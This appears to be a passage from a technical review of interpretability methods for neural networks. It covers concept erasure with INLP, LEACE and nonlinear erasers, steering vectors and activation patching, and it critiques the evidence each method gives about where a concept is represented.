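No control of this kind shows that the network uses the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence, and measuring how much its predictions suffered. To remove the property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020):

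1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the component of every activation that lies along the probe's weight vectors.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

The table shows the results at BERT's last layer. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and before any removal it predicted about 94% of words correctly.

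| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted, of 768 | Words correct afterwards | Words correct after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

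A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this property does not harm word prediction. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing the property did slightly more damage than random deletion, with 56.9% of predictions correct compared with 57.5%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal.

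The lower rows are harder to interpret. Deleting any 738 of 768 directions ruins the model, so we learn little about grammatical relations from the result. The running example, h = s·a + t·b, shows why INLP deletes so much. The first round deletes the component along the reading direction w, which leaves (0.6s + t)·b, as the first section showed. This still has a correlation of 0.51 with s, so a second round deletes the direction b. Nothing is left, and t has been destroyed along with s, although s has only one writing direction.

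*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) deletes the difference-in-means direction instead. For gender in word representations, one such projection protected against linear classifiers as well as many rounds of INLP did. Once linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, further rounds of INLP had about the same effect as random projections.

### The LEACE formula

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call a concept linearly guarded if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. They prove that an edit achieves this exactly when it makes the average activation the same for all of the concept's values.

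If all groups have the same mean, a linear predictor does no better than a constant under a convex loss. The predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean, and because the loss is convex, the average loss over the group is at least the loss of that average output. When the means are equal, the average output is the same for every group, so a constant predictor with that output does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight along the difference reduces the loss of logistic regression.

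An affine edit therefore succeeds exactly when it deletes every direction in which activations covary with the labels. Many edits do this. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, and W is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix C, assumed invertible. Multiplying by W whitens the activations, so that they have variance 1 in every direction. P projects orthogonally onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the labels. For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

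r(h) = h − δ·(v·(h − μ)), with v = C⁻¹δ/(δ·C⁻¹δ),

where δ is the covariance of the activation with the label and points along the difference in means. The vector v is proportional to the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE thus reads the concept with a probe and subtracts it along the difference in means, so it uses a reading direction and an estimated writing direction together.

In the running example, δ = a and v = w. Since w·h = s, LEACE subtracts s·a and leaves t·b. Deleting the component along a instead leaves (0, 0.8t) and causes a mean squared change of 1.36, compared with 1 for LEACE.

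LEACE also gives corresponding results in equivalent networks, such as the two described earlier. The second network has activation (s, t), and the matrix M relates it to the first. The table shows each edit applied to both networks.

| Edit | Result in first network | Same result, converted by M | Result of the edit in second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete component along reading direction | (0.6s + t)·b | (0, 0.6s + t) | (0, t) |
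| Delete component along writing direction | (0, 0.8t) | (−0.6t, t) | (0, t) |
| LEACE | t·b | (0, t) | (0, t) |

The last two columns agree only for LEACE. Orthogonal deletion along the reading direction erases s completely in one network but fails in the other. LEACE's columns agree because, in general, M turns δ into Mδ and v into M⁻ᵀv, so the term LEACE subtracts changes in the same way as the activation. Belrose and colleagues prove a related fact, that the same LEACE edit is the smallest possible for every inner product, so its result does not depend on how one measures lengths and angles.

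LEACE deletes at most one fewer dimension than the concept has values. When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 parts of speech, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left the parts of speech partly predictable. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech, because word prediction suffered most when INLP edited layer 6 but when LEACE edited layer 11. The INLP result probably reflected the hundreds of other directions that INLP removed.

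Even a small edit can have side effects. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces of the same size had no effect, which suggests that the model relies heavily on the directions LEACE removed. But the loss of Pythia 6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57. That is higher than the 2.66 expected of a model that predicted tokens only from their frequency, so the edit must have disrupted more than the use of grammar.

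### Two subspaces that both contain the concept

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) proposes four measures for a concept subspace, each of which uses linear probes.

- Retention is the accuracy with which a probe predicts the concept from the activation's part inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy with which a probe predicts the concept from what remains after removing that part.
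- Purity is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace, so a high value is good.
- Interference is the error rate for the second concept in what remains, so a low value is good.

They used one set of data to estimate each subspace, another to train the probes and a third to test them. The first experiment used BERT's activations for short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The second used HuBERT, a speech model, with phones (the individual sounds of speech) and speakers as the concepts.

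The table gives retention, then leakage, for four ways of estimating the subspace. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis are linear probes, so they estimate reading directions. The covariance method uses the directions in which activations covary with the labels. "Whole activation" is the accuracy of a probe given the full activation, and "guessing" is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

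| Concept | Whole activation | Guessing | Logistic regression | Discriminant analysis | Covariance | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.1% | 53.5% | 99.3 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 99.0 | 99.1 / 58.6 | 99.3 / 58.6 |
| Profession | 74.7% | 30.0% | 77.7 / 63.8 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.0 / 30.0 |
| Phones | 87.8% | 7.8% | 87.0 / 85.6 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 82.6 / 29.6 |
| Speakers | 79.9% | 2.7% | 47.3 / 63.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 | 48.9 / 54.4 |

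Logistic regression and LEACE each find a subspace that fully retains gender. Removing the logistic regression subspace leaves gender almost as predictable as before, while removing the LEACE subspace leaves it predictable only slightly above chance. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept may have several high-retention subspaces, and that the shape of any one of them is weak evidence about the concept. They attribute this to redundancy in the activations. Redundancy may well contribute, but deleting along a reading direction leaves some of the concept behind even without redundancy, as in the running example.

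The table fits this second explanation closely. LEACE has almost the same retention as discriminant analysis in every row, and the same leakage as the covariance method. One would expect this from an edit that reads along one set of directions and deletes along another. A researcher who reports only retention cannot tell which set a method has found.

Purity and interference can depend on which of two concepts is removed. Removing LEACE's gender subspace raised the error rate for profession from 25.3% to 26.5%, while removing its profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The profession subspace is likely to include part of what distinguishes the genders, because it has many more dimensions and professions differ in their share of women.

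### New data

LEACE makes the group means equal in the data used to fit it, so any remaining leakage comes from new data. Gender leakage was small in the original BERT (58.6% accuracy after erasure, compared with 53.5% for guessing) but larger after fine-tuning on profession classification (68.5%). For phones, accuracy after erasure was 29.6%, nearly four times the rate for guessing.

Sampling error explains part of this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the squared difference in means remaining on new data is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used for fitting. Halving the remaining difference therefore takes about four times as many examples.

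More examples of the same kind do not help if the fitting data lack some of the concept's values. Naowarat and colleagues fitted the speaker subspace on 40 people and tested it on 40 others. Leakage was 54.4%, but it fell to the guessing rate when they used the same data to fit the subspace and train the probes. With 1,172 speakers in the fitting data, leakage was still 39.7% for a 40-dimensional subspace. Extending the subspace to 500 dimensions reduced leakage to 6.9%, but a probe could then recognise about 70% of phones from the "speaker" subspace alone. The original 40-dimensional subspace captured the differences among 40 particular voices, but these results give no evidence of a compact subspace for speaker identity in general.

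### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

Groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. An earlier section added an interaction to the running example, so that h = s·a + t·b + 0.5·s·t·b. LEACE again subtracts s·a, which leaves t(1 + 0.5s)·b. The average of this remaining vector is zero for both values of s, so s is linearly guarded. But the vector has length 1.5 when s = +1 and 0.5 when s = −1, so a classifier that measures length recovers s perfectly.

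Much the same happens in trained networks. He and colleagues erased facial attributes from the activations of four image models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They measured classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. A linear probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes reached between 0.54 and 0.55, while small nonlinear networks reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the information survived in a form that linear classifiers cannot use.

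Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to remove the rest with a projection too. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the mean, as similar as possible across values of the concept. One version runs LEACE first, because approximately matching the distributions does not ensure that the means match. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else, so no choice is best in general.

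A projection can succeed only if the concept lies within a subspace that can be removed without losing other concepts. This condition fails in the example with the interaction, where every projection that keeps any part of the activation leaves s readable by some classifier. A nonlinear edit can still remove s and keep t by replacing each remaining coefficient with its sign.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, make nonlinear edits of this kind by giving every activation its own direction.

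1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept.
2. For each activation, find the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest.
3. Keep only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations vary, and take a short step that reduces the activation's component along it.
4. Repeat, training a new probe every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal often exposes another.

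Step 3 is meant to protect other concepts, and it assumes that natural activations occupy only a small, curved region of the space. Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings, including 13 language models. Their best version, which starts with LEACE and a second projection, erased more of the concept than the strongest earlier nonlinear method when both were allowed the same damage to other concepts. But the direction differs between activations, so this result does not give the concept a single location.

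Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns the activation h into a code z, and a decoder that reconstructs h from z together with the concept's value c. A penalty pushes z toward independence from c. If z is exactly independent of c, no classifier of any kind can use z to predict the concept. If reconstruction is also perfect, no other code that is independent of c preserves more of h.

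The guarantee assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, and training may not reach either ideal condition. The guarantee also leaves open what z represents. In the running example, z = t meets both conditions, but so does z = s·t, because s·t is independent of s and, together with s, determines t. If z = s·t, changing only c in the decoder also changes t. Even perfect erasure of s therefore does not determine whether z represents t or s·t. The theorems on unlabelled data describe the same difficulty, although here the researcher has labels for s.

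### Concepts that overlap or depend on each other

Two concepts can be independent in the data and still have nearly parallel writing directions. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that a linear edit that deletes one direction and leaves another unchanged must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. In the running example, ρ = 0.6 and the minimum factor is 1.25, which LEACE attains. At ρ = 0.99 the minimum is about 7, so small errors elsewhere in the activation can become large.

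At ρ = −1, no linear edit can separate the concepts. Samanta and colleagues studied this case in small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with features A and B at opposite ends of one axis. LEACE reduced the AUROC for B at the output from 0.85 to 0.50, but it also raised the squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.044.

Training only the output layer to suppress B had a quite different effect. B's output became almost silent, with an AUROC of 0.50, and the error for A did not change. But restoring only the constant added to B's output brought the AUROC back to 0.82. B was still in the activation, because this training had not changed it.

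When Samanta and colleagues also trained the encoder, the AUROC of a linear probe on the activation fell from 0.87 to 0.51, close to chance. A more flexible probe based on decision trees still scored 0.72. Adding a little noise reduced this to 0.50, so B had probably survived only as a very faint signal. These are tiny models with artificial features, but they show that a concept may still be present when the output shows no sign of it or when a linear probe fails to detect it.

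Other concepts have separate directions but are correlated in the data. Suppose that t agrees with s on three quarters of the inputs in the running example. The covariance of h with s is then a + 0.5b. LEACE subtracts s·(a + 0.5b) and leaves (t − 0.5s)·b. The average of what remains is the same for both values of s, as the guarantee requires. But among inputs with t = +1, the coefficient of b is 0.5 if s = +1 and 1.5 if s = −1, so anyone who knows t can read s with a threshold. Even without knowing t, guessing that s has the same sign as the coefficient is correct 75% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses and not the number of correct guesses.

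He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. The covariance between the edited activation and s has two parts, one from differences within each value of t and one from the association between s and t. If a linear probe can still detect a difference in means between the values of t, the second part is not zero. The total can then be zero only if the first part cancels it, so s must remain linearly detectable within at least one value of t.

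They therefore propose an eraser that removes only the differences within each value of t. In the example, it subtracts (s − 0.5t)·a and leaves t·(0.5a + b). The remainder depends only on t, so it predicts s no better than t does.

A more realistic test used chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which is used to treat that condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The table gives AUROC on new patients for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

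| Classifier | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis, better of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the diagnosis much harder to decode linearly but hid the tube no better than the alternative did. Common checks would have missed the remaining leak. After LEACE, a classifier that did not know the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.80, below the 0.89 obtained from the diagnosis alone. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated, erasing within groups offered little advantage except for the most strongly associated pairs.

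### From erasure to location

LEACE makes linear probes fail on the data it was fitted to, whatever the labels are. If we labelled activations by tossing a coin, the means of the two groups would differ slightly by chance, and LEACE would make them equal by deleting one direction. A linear probe's failure on the fitting data is therefore not evidence that the network had stored the concept in the deleted direction.

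The reverse can also happen. In the running example with independent concepts, we can label each input by whether s and t have the same sign. Both groups have a mean activation of zero, so the label is linearly guarded before any edit and LEACE deletes nothing. Yet a nonlinear classifier can recover the label perfectly from the activation.

For a concept with two values, every affine edit that achieves linear guardedness must delete the difference in means, so the direction to delete is unique in this narrow sense. But that direction depends on the dataset as well as the network. With the same network and writing directions, the direction to delete is a when s and t are independent and a + 0.5b when they agree on three quarters of the inputs. Deleting a direction may therefore be enough to prevent linear classifiers from detecting the concept on one dataset, even if the concept is also present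 elsewhere in the activation or would require a different deletion on other data.

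## Evidence from steering

To test a direction by steering, researchers add it to the model's activations and check whether the output changes as the concept would require. A change like this shows that the direction affects the concept, but the direction may also affect other things, and other directions might have worked equally well.

### Vectors from contrasting prompts

Activation addition makes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one that expresses the concept and one that does not. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the method, which subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's at a chosen layer and adds the difference at one token position during generation. Contrastive activation addition takes the difference at the last token of each prompt, averages it over many pairs, and adds this average, the difference-in-means vector, at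 every generated token.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, so a good pair differs only in the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects per concept. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues had language models write 1,000 pairs of stories for each of 1,036 contrasts, such as formality and casualness, with both stories in a pair sharing a setup. They steered three models with vectors for 1,035 of the contrasts and had another model rate the answers for expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best layer and strength, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. They stress that a concept defines a vector only together with its opposite. Contrasting formal text with casual text may give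 a different vector from contrasting it with rude text.

### Correlated examples

In the running example, let s be formality and t sentiment. Suppose three quarters of the formal prompts are positive and three quarters of the casual prompts are negative, which gives s and t a correlation of 0.5. Then t averages 0.5 among formal prompts and −0.5 among casual ones, so the difference in means is 2a + b. This difference points along a + 0.5b = (1.3, 0.4), not along the writing direction a = (1, 0).

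These directions are only 17 degrees apart (cosine 0.96), but adding enough of the vector to make a casual text formal also moves its sentiment halfway from negative to positive. Collecting more prompts of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the same tilted vector. If we instead balance the examples, by computing the difference separately for positive and negative prompts and averaging the two results, we get 2a, without the tilt.

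If we know the sentiment direction b, we could instead delete the vector's component along b. This overshoots, because the result is perpendicular to b and therefore a multiple of the reading direction w.

| Vector added to h | Change in formality | Change in sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | 0 |
| a + 0.5b | +1 | +0.5 |
| a + 0.5b without its component along b | +1 | −0.6 |

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a correlation. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, sorted the prompts into five topics, and built a skewed dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The vector for a concept was its mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. On the skewed data, this vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell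 from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the vector's component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so overshooting was evidently not a serious problem here.

That repair requires topic labels, but the method that Xenos and colleagues propose needs only concept labels. It keeps the part of the vector along directions in which the target concept's examples vary more than those of the other concepts. On the skewed data it scored 0.543, and its vectors had a cosine of only 0.07 with the topic direction.

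A model's own answers can introduce a similar correlation. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. On contradictory pairs, the model almost always outputs "contradiction" when it succeeds and "entailment" when it fails. The difference between successful and failed runs therefore mainly captures a preference for one label over the other, and steering with it may change the answer without improving the reasoning.

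### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behavior cannot determine a steering vector, however good the examples are. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the token scores with respect to the activation. It has one row per token and one column per activation dimension.

1. For a small strength α, adding αv to the activation changes the scores by approximately αJv.
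2. Suppose that Jn = 0 for some non-zero vector n. Then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect to first order.
3. Any multiple of n also works. Infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, therefore fit the same behavior.

The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. In the earlier example with the activation (s, t, st), the third coordinate had no effect on any token score, so steering with (1, 0, 0) and with (1, 0, 1) would change the scores by the same amounts, although these vectors are 45 degrees apart.

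The algebra is correct, but it concerns what outputs alone can determine. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume a researcher who also sees the activations at one layer. This researcher can compute the difference in means, and enough examples from a fixed source determine it. The outputs would not determine whether the model uses all of that difference.

They computed difference-in-means vectors at the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 50 prompt pairs for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Their sample pair for formality contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text message to a friend about the quarter, so the medium and the reader also differ.

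They then steered each model with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and used classifiers to score the answers to 100 test prompts. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the means divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

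A second experiment compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects on behavior differed by an effect size of only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behavior cannot establish which direction represents a trait.

### Is there a null space?

A fixed vector n can have no detectable effect on the output across all prompts only if it lies in the null space of J for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath assert that prompts share a null space, but they do not measure whether this is true.

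At the last layer, J is essentially the matrix of token vectors. If the differences between token vectors span all dimensions, as the diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues requires, adding any non-zero vector to the activation changes the ratio between some pair of token probabilities. The exception is a small step along the activation itself, which has no effect in most models because they rescale the final activation to a standard size before computing the scores. But that direction differs from prompt to prompt.

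A direction in an earlier layer would have no effect on the output if it left every later component unaffected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no subspace that leaves all later components unaffected. This makes an exact shared null space less likely, but it does not exclude directions whose effects happen to cancel.

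There is better evidence for an approximate null space. In GPT-2 Small, *FishBack* (2026) found that the directions that noticeably move the prediction have an effective rank of 17% of the 768 dimensions at layer 11 and 2.4% at layer 3. In models with about 8 billion parameters, the effective rank was below ten. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) followed small changes through all layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found an effective rank of about 7 out of 4,096. But effective rank mostly counts the dominant directions. If one direction has ten times the effect of each of 99 others, the effective rank is about 20, even though the output depends on all 100.

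The dominant directions may also vary between prompts. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, average JᵀJ over many texts and note that the average can have a higher rank than the matrix for any single text. They estimate an effective rank of 1,990 out of 2,304 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130 that extends beyond the number of dimensions.

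Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the null space of J takes up 94% of the dimensions in Llama and 86% in Qwen. They estimated these figures by recording activations for 200 prompts and counting the directions in which the activations varied, rather than computing them from J. Two hundred points vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would count at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as null space whatever J was. The percentages also don't follow from their counts, since 57 directions out of 4,096 would leave 98.6%, not the reported 94%. Steering along a direction can also have a large effect even if activations do not vary in that direction. They acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of J.

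### How large was the perturbation?

The perpendicular vectors in the main test had length 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report the length of v, which was an ordinary difference in means. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector would have turned it by only about 6 degrees, so similar results would be unsurprising whether or not a null space exists.

Another test in the same paper used perpendicular vectors of the same length as v and measured the distance between the resulting sets of next-token scores. The table gives the results for two of the traits.

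| Model and trait | Unsteered vs. v | v vs. v plus perpendicular vector | v vs. random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 100.9 |
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 86.2 |

Across all five traits and both models, adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 54 to 105% as far as adding v did. If the perpendicular vectors lay in the null space, the middle column would be close to zero.

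The last column involves a larger change to the activation than the middle one. It shows the effect of replacing v with a random vector of the same length, and since the two vectors are almost perpendicular, the activation moves by √2 times that length. If all directions had equal effects, the ratio of the middle column to the last would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the middle column is smaller, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. For Qwen the ratios are 0.67 to 0.73, as one would expect if neither v nor the perpendicular vector were special. For Llama they are lower, mainly because v has a larger effect than a perpendicular vector of the same length.

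Other models also respond more strongly to contrastive directions. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, rotating an early-layer activation towards a difference-in-means vector, such as the one from English to Mandarin, begins to change a late layer. Rotating it in a random direction has a similar effect only at much larger angles. A direction with almost no effect under J may therefore still matter at the strengths people use for steering, because J describes only small steps.

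### Similar scores and equivalent vectors

Two vectors will also produce similar trait scores if neither has much effect on the trait. The table above confirms that v changed the next-token scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering also reliably shifted the traits, but their tables of trait effect sizes compare only steered outputs with one another. Another version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, states that perpendicular perturbations achieve 95 to 100% of the original efficacy. This is informative only if it means a percentage of the shift from the unsteered score. If unsteered text scored 0.70 and steered text 0.72, a vector with no effect would still reach 97% of the steered score.

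One of the two sentiment vectors is a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary. The software could equally well have returned its negative, which has a cosine of +0.54 with v. To first order, opposite vectors have opposite effects, so if the component had raised sentiment as much as v did, its negative would have lowered it, and the two methods would have seemed to disagree. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much. A principal component also need not be a sentiment vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every pair of activations differs by the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector, but other methods, including one based on principal components, often do not.

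With 100 independent answers per condition, Cohen's d has a standard error of about 0.14. Even if two vectors had identical effects, the absolute value of d would average about 0.11, close to the reported 0.12 and 0.13. These results are consistent with no difference, but the 95% margin of error for a single comparison is about 0.28, so they don't rule out a difference above the 0.2 threshold. Demonstrating equivalence would require the whole confidence interval to lie within limits chosen in advance, preferably small compared with the effect of steering itself.

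Some of the differences were larger. In a test with 50 random directions per trait, the average effect size (Cohen's d) for sentiment was 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen. In another test, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the values near 0.7 to the higher variance of the classifiers' scores on these traits. But Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation, so a higher variance would make d smaller for a given difference.

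Many different vectors can change one trait equally, even without a null space. All three vectors in the table on correlated examples raise formality by 1. A formality classifier would rate them as equivalent, although they affect sentiment differently and every non-zero vector in that two-dimensional space changes something. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given reading direction. Adding such a vector to v would therefore hardly change a formality score, even if it changed the topic or word choice. The classifier results support the claim that many vectors work, but not the claim that most of a vector's components have no effect on the output. Studies that measure several concepts at once, like the steering experiments of Mueller and colleagues, can detect such side effects.

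### Dormant pathways

Activation patching along a unit vector v is a related intervention that copies a concept's value from one prompt to another. It replaces the activation h from one prompt with h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where h′ is the activation from the other prompt. This uses v both to read the value from h′ and to write it into h.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, since it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

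Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The third unit, which normally carries x to the output, is unchanged. The patch only appears to locate x, because it uses the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

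Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives some milk to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". They trained a direction to transfer information about which name comes first, and patched it between prompts that differ in the order of the names. They did this in the residual stream and in a fully connected layer with 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of that layer's hidden activation have no effect on any prompt, so the layer does have an exact null space.

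In the table, a 100% reduction means that the model's average preference for the correct name disappears.

| Patched part | Reduction in preference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the fully connected layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole fully connected layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
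| Same direction without the part that the relevant later components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the fully connected layer has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, so the effect does not reflect what the layer normally contributes. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, keeps most of its effect when they remove the part of the direction that is ignored.

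In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), some of the researchers who developed the method for training such directions object to the word "illusion". They regard a null-space component as an ordinary feature of distributed representations, because activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores. They also apply the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which is the correct direction. Without its null-space part, patching changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject it.

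This result depends on Wu and colleagues using the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output becomes 5 again. But the same is true of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because removing the null-space part from either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The test cannot identify the correct direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling.

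Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find anything, since the same method reached 70% in their test on the residual stream. They point out that a model's preference can halve without changing its answer, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a single one that shifts the preference by almost half is important. On either view, patching the whole layer does not help to transfer the order of the names.

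Steering with a fixed vector avoids part of this problem, because the null-space component then adds nothing, but it can still activate a dormant pathway. Adding (0, 2, 0) to the toy network's hidden units raises the output by 4, even though the second unit is otherwise zero for every input. So an effect on the output is not evidence that the network normally uses the same mechanism.

### One concept in several formats

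In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether vectors for a concept depend on how the prompt presents it. They used seven relations between words, such as antonyms and singular–plural pairs, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They extracted the vectors from the outputs of attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) in two Llama and two Qwen models.

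Function vectors combine the heads whose outputs do most to restore the correct answer when researchers insert them into a scrambled prompt. Concept vectors combine the heads whose outputs for the same relation are most similar across formats. In all four models, the two sets of top five heads did not overlap.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across formats, whereas concept vectors were more stable. To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts that mixed examples of antonyms and English-to-French translations. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2% before steering. The table shows which token gained most when they added an antonym vector from each format.

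| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The token "su" probably begins "sucré", French for sweet, and the bracket precedes the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The function vectors therefore encode the format as well as the relation. The differences between them cannot lie in a null space, since the vectors lead to different outputs. Concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats, but usually smaller ones, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

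The way Opiełka and colleagues computed the vectors may explain part of the near-orthogonality. Each vector is an average rather than a difference, so it includes whatever all prompts in a format share. Function vectors within the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations, so most of each vector must reflect something other than the relation. Subtracting one relation's vector from another's within each format would remove this shared part.

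Difference vectors can be stable when only the surroundings of a text change. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories to Qwen3-8B in five ways, for example as a user's message or as the model's own answer. The resulting difference-in-means vectors had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This is a milder test than switching to multiple choice, because the stories stayed the same and the vectors came only from activations on the story tokens.

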